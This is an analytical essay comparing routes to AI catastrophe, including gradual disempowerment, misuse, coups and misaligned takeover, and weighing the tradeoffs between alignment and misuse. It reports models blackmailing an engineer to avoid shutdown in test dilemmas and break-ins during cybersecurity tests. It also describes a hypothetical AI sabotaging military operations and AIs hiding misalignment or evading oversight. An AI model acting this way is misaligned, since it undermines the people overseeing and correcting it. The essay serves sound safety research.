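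Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because nothing about the links between them favours human welfare. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If wages collapse and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Giving citizens more direct power over the state might help, but it would also leave the state more exposed to whatever preferences they had absorbed from an AI-made culture.

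In relative disempowerment, the milder result, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. In either case, people may still hold office and sign laws.

During gradual disempowerment, AI systems can follow their instructions the whole time. Signs of the change would be everywhere but easy to misread. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the first stage of automation and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers are secure. The paper therefore proposes tracking AI's own share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, and how complex legislation has become. People could in principle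 stop the process at many points, but a firm or country that holds back alone falls behind the others.

### The four routes compared

The speeds in this table are rough, since nobody has watched any of these routes run to the end.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | Training gives an AI aims that nobody intended | Someone who wants to do harm gets a capable AI | A person or small group gets AI that can replace human helpers | Firms, states and individuals find AI cheaper or better than people |
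| Who intends the harm? | No person | The attacker | The plotters, who may not see it as harm | Nobody |
| Must the AI be obedient? | No, it has to disobey | Yes, to the attacker | Yes, to the plotters | It can be, to each of its users |
| How fast? | Possibly sudden, after a long hidden stage | Weeks to years of preparation, then a quick attack | Months or years of preparation, then perhaps days | Years or decades |
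| What warning? | Early failures, then fewer signs as AI gets better at hiding | Suspicious use of hosted models, little from downloaded ones | Visible command and access, invisible loyalties | Many signs that look like prosperity |
| Who holds power at the end? | AI systems | Usually whoever held it before, or nobody after a collapse | One person or a small group | Institutions that AI runs, with people nominally in charge |
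| Where could people stop it? | Training, testing, limits on access, monitoring | Access to models and materials, defence, recovery | Before one group controls enough AI | At many points, if firms and states act together |

The routes differ most in the obedience row. Reliably obedient AI would almost eliminate the risk of misalignment, but it would help people trying to misuse AI or seize power. It also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any single system misbehaving.

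### Decisive and accumulative risk

A catastrophe that seems sudden may also have been building for years. Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI risk "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

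Suppose a society can survive any shock up to size 10, and each smaller harm, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud or a loss of trust in elections, lowers that limit by 1. After eight such harms, a shock of size 3 is fatal. Preventing two of the earlier harms would have let the society survive it. Preventing the shock itself would have gained little if another of the same size was likely to follow.

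Kasirzadeh's larger aim is to connect two debates that researchers often treat separately, one about existential risks and the other about the "social" risks of AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of those social harms are also causes of existential risk, and people who work on them are already helping to prevent a catastrophe. That depends on whether the harms build on one another, since a society may recover from one before the next occurs.

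Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis resembles gradual disempowerment, but it ends in collapse, whereas a disempowered humanity could live in an economy that never stops growing. Accumulative risk also includes harm from deliberate attackers, so it spans more than one column of the table. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI-run institutions can leave people less protected against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up their loss of power.

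### Is gradual disempowerment a separate risk?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he labels very rough, that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in power. He accepts that every human could lose power even after developers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He still takes slow losses of power seriously when they leave an elite in charge.

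Davidson's economic argument is that when AI does all the work and people stop earning wages, humans will by default still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push the wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because it is easy to make more AI systems. The systems would then have nothing left to save or spend, and if they did have money left, governments could tax it. People could also have AI invest their money for them. None of this helps someone who owns nothing, so Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated, but in human hands. If humans have the money, they will decide which films, news and companions AI systems produce.

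Kulveit replied in the discussion below the notes that it is hard to keep a share of an economy that is changing beyond recognition. The English landed aristocracy, an example from the original paper, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit added that property and tax revenue exist only while the state enforces them, so relying on ownership makes citizens more dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author pointed out that people who lose their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

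Kulveit also gave an example of income that belongs to someone only in name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over the money. One reader objected that British kings lost power through force and the threat of it, rather than through quiet, gradual change. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way politely because they knew what could happen if they resisted. If the reader's account is the right comparison, a few violent AI takeovers might come first, followed by peaceful surrenders, which sounds more like misalignment than gradual disempowerment.

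The same co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Davidson replied that such rules favor the people who are allowed to invest over everyone else, including AI systems. On this point the objection supports his argument, because it gives a reason to expect power concentration.

Kulveit's reply is stronger on culture. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture forms those preferences, so money is a poor defence against whoever produces it. Kulveit claims that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson called the point interesting but answered that humans would own the AI systems that make culture, which weakens the comparison. But ownership may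 not help much if the owners are companies competing for attention, because their shareholders can get rich from material that shifts everyone's values, including their own.

### Whom the state's AI obeys

The disagreement is sharpest over governments. Davidson can't see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. There are only dozens of them, they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen, and they would have strong reasons to agree on a way to prevent it.

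Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems produce, leaving no human with real power. If they serve the president personally, the result is a dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice this and change the instructions. That is a fair question about a small, united leadership, but in a large democracy perhaps nobody would have the authority to change them alone, because constitutional checks on power are meant to prevent that.

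Another co-author gives two reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate even with good advice. They may have no obvious way to divide the gains from cooperating. And some would accept their AI taking over in a hundred years if they could be rich and powerful until then. Each leader who accepts this trade puts pressure on the rest, because even those who care about the long run have to stay competitive in the meantime.

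This co-author worries most that safer AI will perform worse, in which case developers may know how to build aligned systems but not use them because their competitors don't. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 includes a small example of this pressure. The company trained one version with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. It chose the second version as Mythos 5 because employees found it much more usable, and it now considers that choice a mistake. The case shows that a developer can have a partial remedy and not use it. It doesn't show that competition will always have this effect, since the evidence at the time was unclear and later models did better.

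If misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, systems whose faults everyone knows and tolerates are a borderline case. Much of the dispute is about this definition. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. It does require misalignment if "aligned" means that the AI has solved every problem of AI safety. But the disagreement isn't only about definitions, because Davidson replied that even with the narrower meaning he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

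Davidson finds one version of gradual disempowerment distinctive. AI systems might never seek power but still serve people badly, giving users a little of what they want and diverting the rest of their effort to worthless ends. He doubts that this would last, because millions of AI systems could spend years researching alignment. They would make progress if they were aligned well enough, and if they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be ordinary misalignment. He concedes that they might neither resist nor be motivated to help.

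He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might look after their interests better than they could. So "institutions that AI runs" in the table may describe a good future if those institutions still do what people would want. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that nobody could correct the institutions if they stopped doing so.

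### Waiting to see

Davidson concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes obvious, it may be too late to resist, but a slower process gives people time to understand it, use AI to find solutions and, if everyone is losing out, agree that something must be done.

This would be convincing if people's ability to respond stayed the same while their understanding grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to shrink, because people would respond through politics, public debate and money, the same things they are losing. The co-author who worries about competition adds that the race between AI companies is already doing this kind of damage. Neither side has measured how quickly that ability would decline. If it declines slowly, Davidson is right to put the faster dangers first.

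In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. In Jedlička's view, the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and they largely leave out feedback that slows the process, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were.

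Countries also differ. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects several paths and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Before AI arrives, people may even react to what they expect from it strongly enough to change how it develops, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

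The criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to make revolts much harder. If the people who control those forces put down an uprising, they will probably hold power afterwards. The conflict Jedlička predicts would then lead to Davidson's conclusion, a future in which a few humans rule.

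### The table without its last column

If Davidson is right, most of the last column belongs under misalignment and power concentration, and both columns would have to be broadened. Misalignment would include AI that never seizes anything but serves people badly while they give it more and more to do. Power concentration would include cases without plotters, in which competition removes most people's influence and leaves owners and officials on top. It could then be deliberate or unintended, and could take days or decades. A planner who deleted the last column without broadening the other two would look only for plots and could miss an elite that gained power without one.

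In World 1, the invented example used earlier, gradual disempowerment contributed 5 percentage points to a 30% chance of a bad future. Suppose 4 of those points should be counted under power concentration instead. The chance of a bad future through power concentration then rises from 10% to 14%, and the 1% left for gradual disempowerment is about a tenth of the chance from misalignment, in line with Davidson's guess. The total is still 30%. Legal limits on who may command powerful AI, which cut the risk from power concentration by 40%, now appear to reduce the total by 5.6 points instead of 4. But they achieve the extra 1.6 only if they also restrain people who came to dominate through ownership, and a law about who may give orders to an AI army probably wouldn't.

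## Does guarding against one bad outcome make another more likely?

A precaution can fail to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. A law about who may command AI systems, for example, would not stop people who dominate through ownership. A precaution can also work as intended but make a different danger worse. Alignment could do this, because the obedience that protects people from uncontrolled AI is also what a would-be dictator needs.

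### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma between takeover by a misaligned AGI and misuse of an aligned one. They count using an aligned AGI to seize power as misuse. They assume in both cases that an AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could do so should accept that the people controlling an aligned one could too.

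Critics of the takeover half doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek so much power. One objection is that extreme power may be hardly more useful than a moderate amount. A system with the goal of running a factory well might gain more from studying factories than from conquering a country, and conquest has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system. How much the system gains from conquest depends on its goal. "Have fun tonight" has an end point, while "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more resources always help. Commercial incentives favour AI with open-ended goals. The system could also study factories while seeking power, much as people who know that water matters most for survival still look after their health in other ways.

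Another objection is that an AGI might not have a single goal to maximise. Training might instead give it a collection of habits, each triggered by certain situations, and such a system might never pursue power consistently. The reply is that planning is useful for so many tasks that anything worth calling an AGI will probably be able to plan, and a system that plans will notice that power helps. Even a collection of habits could include grabbing power, because training reinforces the habits that work.

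These replies make takeover credible but don't show that it is likely, and the paper claims no more than that. It offers unconvinced readers a comparison. Suppose superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave humanity were heading to Earth, and every theory about their intentions turned out to be flawed. They might come in peace, but nobody would be comfortable with the situation.

Even if these objections are right, an AI that acts from habit, or whose goals have an end point, could be misaligned and still be less likely to attempt a takeover.

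The claim about misuse comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that it follows from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, including helping them dominate other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the danger is real but don't think it follows from the definition, because an AI is always aligned to some group, and the people at risk are those outside it, whose wishes count for nothing. That is nearly everyone if the group is the board of one company, but nobody if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally.

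Alignment also comes in degrees and can lapse over time. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match the group's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the group changes its mind. Someone carrying out a plot over several years will have to revise it, and so needs a dynamically aligned AI. Static alignment is therefore safer against long plots, but it can turn into misalignment when people's goals change. Partial alignment could combine the two dangers if it was too weak to prevent an AI takeover but good enough for someone to carry out one catastrophic attack.

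This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma. Other things being equal, better alignment makes takeover less likely and misuse more likely, but the size of each effect is an empirical question. They add that alignment might be worth pursuing even if it always increased misuse.

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, goes much further. He suggests that democracies, if they allow AGI at all, might work over generations towards an "unaligned symbiotic AGI" to prevent dangerous concentrations of power. His analogies include academia and constitutional courts. Such an AGI would deny a dictator the obedient army, but the comparison with a court is a little too reassuring, because an AGI, unlike a court, might not depend on other people to carry out its decisions.

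### Which techniques raise the risk of misuse?

A definition can't settle how far real alignment work helps the wrong people, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung turn to the techniques themselves.

The most widely used family of methods is learning from feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI system compares the answers. Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including a poisoner asking about toxins. Harmlessness training teaches the model to refuse, but a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. A model that had never learned to be helpful would be much less dangerous, even if it never refused anything. The paper that introduced constitutional AI acknowledges that the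 method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert it while the model runs to make the model more honest. Inserting a different pattern makes the model more dishonest or more inclined to seek power, so the technique gives fine control over the model to anyone able to use it.

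Who can change a model's behavior depends on their access to it. Anyone who can send it messages can try to talk it out of its refusals. Retraining it requires permission to fine-tune, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. Normally only the developer can reach those internals, unless someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

The developer can use every one of these techniques, so aligning AI to everyone is a less reliable way to avoid the problem. A company could train a model to respect the interests of all humanity, but a later chief executive, or a government that coerced the engineers, could retrain it to serve one person. I find this the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on clever outsiders or new methods.

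Some ways of guarding against misalignment make misuse easier. A corrigible AI lets people correct its goals and shut it down, which protects against misalignment, but it would also accept corrections from a usurper. Agency has the opposite effect. A superhuman system that consistently pursued the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but that persistence would also make it more dangerous if its goals were wrong.

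| Approach | Judged effect on misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Probably raises it | Makes models useful for any purpose, and others can repeat the training with worse aims |
| Representation engineering | Probably raises it | Gives fine control over a model's behaviour |
| Corrigibility | Can raise it | The system accepts new goals from whoever is in charge |
| Robustness | No comparably direct way to raise it | Keeps existing behaviour stable, including refusals |
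| AI control | A promising way to reduce the tradeoff | Limits and watches a model without needing to trust it |

Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour the same in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. If it succeeded, users could not talk a model out of its refusals, and nobody would gain a new way to choose what the model does. But people would struggle to redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were wrong from the start. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose "worst-case AI safety", a programme that would look for ways to prevent takeover without also giving people fine control over AI behaviour.

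The verdicts in the table come from reasoning about how each technique works. Nobody has measured how much any of them changes the chance of a catastrophe, and the paper calls the matter "necessarily speculative". Companies want AI that follows instructions because customers pay for it, so much of the extra misuse risk would probably arrive even if nobody did alignment research to prevent takeover. A safety researcher deciding what to work on should count only the risk that the research adds.

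### When "alignment" means different things

The word "alignment" can hide conflicts of this kind. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that researchers pursue under that name:

- *Task reliability*: the AI does what its developers and users want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness*: the AI doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as prejudice or misinformation.
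- *Takeover avoidance*: the AI doesn't work towards outcomes in the world that people would reject.

Someone worried about misinformation will welcome research that reduces hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Because the same research makes models more competent, someone worried about takeover may not welcome it unless it comes with other safeguards. A related improvement, in a model's understanding of its own situation, could help a misaligned model evade oversight or deliberately underperform in a test.

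Another of their examples involves gradual disempowerment. Flattering chatbots can trap people in private bubbles of belief, so making models less flattering may help people keep control of their own views. But one way to do this, training models to contradict users more often, gives AI systems and the companies behind them more authority to overrule people. A researcher who shares the worry about disempowerment might see this as a step towards concentrated power.

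The hallucination example is weaker than it looks because almost anything that makes AI better at its work makes it more competent. The complaint therefore applies to most AI research, and not especially to work on hallucination. Jha and colleagues also haven't measured the effect, and they leave the rate at which reducing hallucination increases abilities relevant to scheming as a question for future research. But their practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. They want researchers to specify which system they are aligning and to what standard. A funder who reads "alignment" in a proposal would then know which danger the project is meant to reduce, and could ask about the others.

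### What a tradeoff needs from a value scale

Suppose an alignment programme lowers the probability of an AI takeover by a percentage points and raises that of a human takeover by b. Call the value lost in an AI takeover L_AI, and the value lost in a human takeover L_H. The programme does more good than harm if

a × L_AI > b × L_H, or equivalently L_H ÷ L_AI < a ÷ b

In the invented World 1, the alignment programme cut the risk of misalignment by 4 points and raised the risk of power concentration by 2 points, so it was worth having unless a human takeover was more than twice as bad as an AI takeover. In World 2, it cut the first risk by 8 points and raised the second by 0.8, so it was worth having unless a human takeover was more than ten times as bad.

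Describing futures on several axes helps a planner estimate a and b, but not the ratio of the losses. For that, the planner has to use a single scale from good to bad.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson tries to compare the two losses, starting with the average character of humans and AIs. People fall well short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models come across as patient, honest and kind. Davidson thinks training explains the difference. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from being selfish during their lives. Developers can reward an AI for decency instead, though as AI becomes superhuman they may increasingly mistakenly reward it for fooling them.

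A comparison of AI and human takeover has to look at the AI systems and people that would actually seize the world, since the average AI or person wouldn't. The spread of their possible values matters as well as the average. We know roughly what people want, since most of them like friendship, games and love, but we know far less about what future AI systems would want.

A made-up example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose scores for values follow a bell curve in each group, averaging 0 for humans and 1 for AI systems. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1 for humans and 3 for AI. Suppose also that any human or AI system scoring below −1 seizes power given the chance. The AI systems that seize power then average about −2.8, compared with about −1.5 for the humans who do, even though AI systems score higher overall.

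Davidson draws a similar picture but qualifies it, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI with admirable goals might still take over to achieve them. If willingness to seize power had nothing to do with the quality of an agent's goals, we would learn nothing about those goals from a takeover, and the averages in the example would stay at 0 and 1. Davidson takes an intermediate view, in which an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI cooperative but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

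Selection applies to people too. They vary enormously in kindness, and the kind of person who seizes absolute power is probably unusually narcissistic, ruthless and indifferent to others. Davidson sees one mitigating factor. Many people behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less to gain from behaving badly.

His next point is that a human ruler may want people to suffer, out of sadism or for revenge. An AI with strange values would have no such motive, and developers will try not to train it to have one. If deliberately inflicted suffering can make a future much worse than an empty one, this consideration could outweigh several of the others.

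The last is competence. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, and Davidson expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats and commitments in a conflict. He considers this very important, but concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, so the argument applies only to rulers who trust their own judgement too much. Absolute rulers may well do so, but a person who used AI to win power would presumably have learned to listen to it.

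### Why some readers prefer a human ruler

Many readers of Forethought's essay were unconvinced. One wrote that, after reading the arguments, they thought human takeover would be better in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty.

Several readers disputed the evidence from AI's good behaviour, arguing that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well during training whatever it wanted, and that AI systems also learn goals their trainers never intended. One gave the example of a system that learned to identify rulers when its trainers wanted it to identify tumours. Another pointed out that this shows only that AI may not want what we tell it to want. People can easily understand a goal of identifying rulers, so the example isn't evidence that AI goals will be alien. The reader who gave the example accepted the criticism but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe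 in human terms, and admitted having no strong evidence for this.

A better argument for the human ruler is that people would probably survive. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, such as being loved, admired or feared. Someone replied that past tyrants kept followers because they needed them, but that a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with artificial companions who were funnier, friendlier and more obedient. That is possible, but the ruler would have to prefer those companions, whereas an AI indifferent to people could wipe them out while doing something else.

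Survival also leaves room for recovery. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart, and the next one might be better. Davidson's side can reasonably reply that a ruler with superhuman advisers would ask them how to make the regime permanent, and might become immortal. Human takeover therefore looks much better if the dictatorship is likely to last only a few decades than if AI can preserve it for as long as civilisation exists.

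Readers also disagreed about how far a dictator's cruelty would reach. One expected most of the universe to be fairly good even under a terrible ruler, since few people have strong wishes about distant galaxies. Another thought a power-hungry ruler would send machines to collect every resource within reach and leave no room for anyone else.

Perhaps the most important objection concerns how hard alignment is. If it is easy, AI takeovers will be rare and the AI that takes over may have fairly decent values. If it is hard, takeovers will be common and much worse. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. In the easy case there is a 5% chance of a takeover, which leaves a future worth 40 out of 100. In the hard case there is a 50% chance, and the future is worth 0. The average value of a future under AI rule is then

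(0.05 × 40) ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 3.6

A planner who simply averaged 40 and 0 would get 20. Most takeovers happen in the hard case, so that case dominates the average.

An average over all takeovers may still be the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to fund alignment research. As another reader noted, the research makes a difference in worlds where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI that is almost aligned may keep some human values, so these takeovers could be milder than most. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* considers the related possibility that a developer's written description of how its model should behave could matter even if training only partly succeeds.

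### Davidson's own doubts

Davidson thinks that extrapolating from today's AI is too optimistic. Current models are pleasant largely because they were trained on human ratings. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software, doing AI research and playing games, scored by computer. That rewards steady progress, efficient use of resources and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI that took over the world with mainly these drives might fill the future with something of almost no value to people. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive from the rest of the training, so he expects a fair amount of value even if the AI wasted large parts of the future.

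The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests make this worry more serious, because the models' recklessness fits Davidson's description of drives that serve the task and little else.

Later research gives a more mixed picture of whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on cases similar to the test raised scores on that test but didn't help in separate audits. Developers can apparently teach something that carries over, but a good test score doesn't show that they have done so. Neither result shows how an AI would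 behave if it had power over the whole world.

Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers. People would occasionally check whether it treated those colleagues and customers well. This should make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover, and make the result better if it attempted one anyway.

I don't think the arguments on either side settle the ratio of the two losses, which could plausibly be above or below 1. Some decisions don't require a precise ratio. Someone who agrees with Davidson that a human takeover would be somewhat worse should still support the alignment programme in World 1, because it is worthwhile there at any ratio below 2.

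### Could a coup prevent something worse?

The ratio may also affect whether preventing a coup is good at all. In the post that introduced the report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argued that preventing coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A reader objected that on those numbers a coup might be good, because if it ended the race to build AI, it could prevent an AI takeover. Losing 10% of the future's value for certain is better than a greater than 10% chance of losing all of it.

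The calculation is right if coups are as likely in worlds headed for an AI takeover as in others. A participant in the discussion doubted this. A successful coup requires AI systems that seize a country and then hand it to the person who gave the orders, which suggests that alignment was going well. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in worlds where a coup would succeed. In those worlds, a coup loses 10 points of value to save 5.

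Another participant thought the evidence suggested the opposite. A country that leaves itself open to a coup has neglected precautions that almost everyone wanted, so it has probably neglected alignment too. The AI behind the coup might also only be pretending to be loyal, and keep the ruler in place for as long as a human figurehead is useful.

Nobody in the exchange had data, and I made up the 5%. But even if human rule would be much the lesser evil, there is a practical reason not to welcome coups. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power when most people oppose the plan and can't help keep the AI in check, which gives a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power itself.

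### Measures that help against several dangers

Many precautions against one bad outcome don't make another more likely. Human and AI takeovers need some of the same things, including control over important institutions and AI with hidden aims, so the same defences can block both. Forethought lists four: alignment audits, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring for suspicious AI activity, and security that prevents insiders from tampering with training. Tight security also protects against misuse by making it harder to steal a model and retrain it for an attack.

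A cynical reader of the post imagined that a leader afraid of a coup might install loyal allies to supervise AI companies, which would make it easier for that leader to seize power. The protection therefore depends on who does the auditing, and auditors who answer to rival institutions are safer than those chosen by one leader.

The character that developers give an AI could also help with more than one danger. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, recall the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, which collapsed after commanders of the Alpha Group special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. AI soldiers that refused such orders would preserve this check on coups. But the exact rules the AI follows matter. In one of the paper's scenarios, a general tells an AI to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law.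 The AI complies because its rules require it to obey the law itself but don't prevent it from creating other AI that doesn't.

An AI's character could also reduce the danger from misalignment. If developers train an AI to have several independent safety traits, such as honesty and deference to humans, failing at one need not be catastrophic. An AI with the wrong goals but a strong dislike of risk might prefer cooperating to attempting a takeover.

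People who fear AI that acts on its own judgement still worry when it refuses orders on moral grounds. MacAskill and Davidson describe a case in which a model sabotages a military operation it considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. They would prefer clear rules on what AI will and won't do, agreed in advance with broad political support. Competition may push companies to give customers whatever they want, but constitutional crises are rare, so a company would lose few customers over how its AI behaves in one.

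*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It counts a global takeover by AI or by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes. This is a statement of intent, and a company that can train a model to refuse its own executives can also train it to obey them, though outside audits would make that harder to do in secret.

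Jha and colleagues also find common ground between their three ideals. Removing dangerous material from training data can help prevent both social harms and takeover without making a model much less useful. Testing by independent evaluators can also help prevent both, provided they test for each, since an audit for demographic bias won't reveal whether a model can copy itself onto other computers.

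Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the most promise in governance. Mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, clear liability for harm and checks on who rents large amounts of computing power could all reduce the risk of takeover or misuse, with no obvious reason to expect the other risk to rise. Publishing a model's weights is an exception. It helps independent safety researchers and stops a few companies from having all the powerful AI, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

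The speed of AI development is more contested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect less racing between companies and countries to reduce both dangers, because competitors in a hurry take less care to prevent either. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes a conflict for a single company. A company that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse by others has a reason to race towards an AI that could defend against them, but racing is one of the worst things it can do if it mainly fears accidents with its own systems. Much of this conflict disappears if its rivals slow down too, since the company then has less to defend against. A shared slowdown could also help against gradual disempowerment, because it would weaken the competitive pressure that makes firms and governments hand decisions to AI before they are ready.

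## How are multi-axis scenario sets built, and do they separate what matters?

A precaution against one danger can make another worse, but planners will notice this only if they test the precaution against a set of futures that includes both dangers. Scenario planning is the usual way to choose those futures. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the technique for business. By the early 1970s they had a scenario in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices, so Shell's managers had already thought about a price shock before one came in 1973.

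Wack later advised against scenarios that differ only in how well things turn out. He wrote in 1985 that managers treat the middle scenario as the forecast if they are given a good, a middling and a bad one, and average the two if they are given only a good and a bad one. Either way, they end up close to the single forecast they started with. The same habit would be unhelpful with AI, because planners would be preparing for a midpoint between a thriving democracy and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, which nobody has described.

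### Combining uncertain factors

Scenario sets for AI often rely on morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. Planners list the most important uncertain factors, give each a few possible settings and write out every combination. They then discard those that make no sense and turn a handful of the others into stories.

Suppose a planner picks three yes-or-no factors:

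- The best AI models are free for anyone to download.
- AI systems do what their operators want.
- The developer can switch off every copy of its model.

These three yes-or-no factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The first and third can't both be true, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have saved. That rules out two of the eight, one in which AI does what operators want and one in which it doesn't. In general, n yes-or-no factors give 2ⁿ combinations, and ruling out one pair of settings removes a quarter of them.

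The method makes people consider combinations they would not have thought of, such as obedient AI in a world with no way to recall it. However, it only combines factors that someone has already listed.

### The UK government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios the office developed in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. The original set was built from five uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the implausible and incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

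The update, published in June 2026, has six uncertainties because the office separated job losses from the spread of AI. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
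| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's job from 2029. Two US companies supply the systems that most people use, and models that anyone can download are about 18 months behind. Businesses automate quickly. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Health care improves and science speeds up. AI is the decisive issue in politics, and there are large protests against it. Managers still approve the big decisions, but they overrule the AI less and less.

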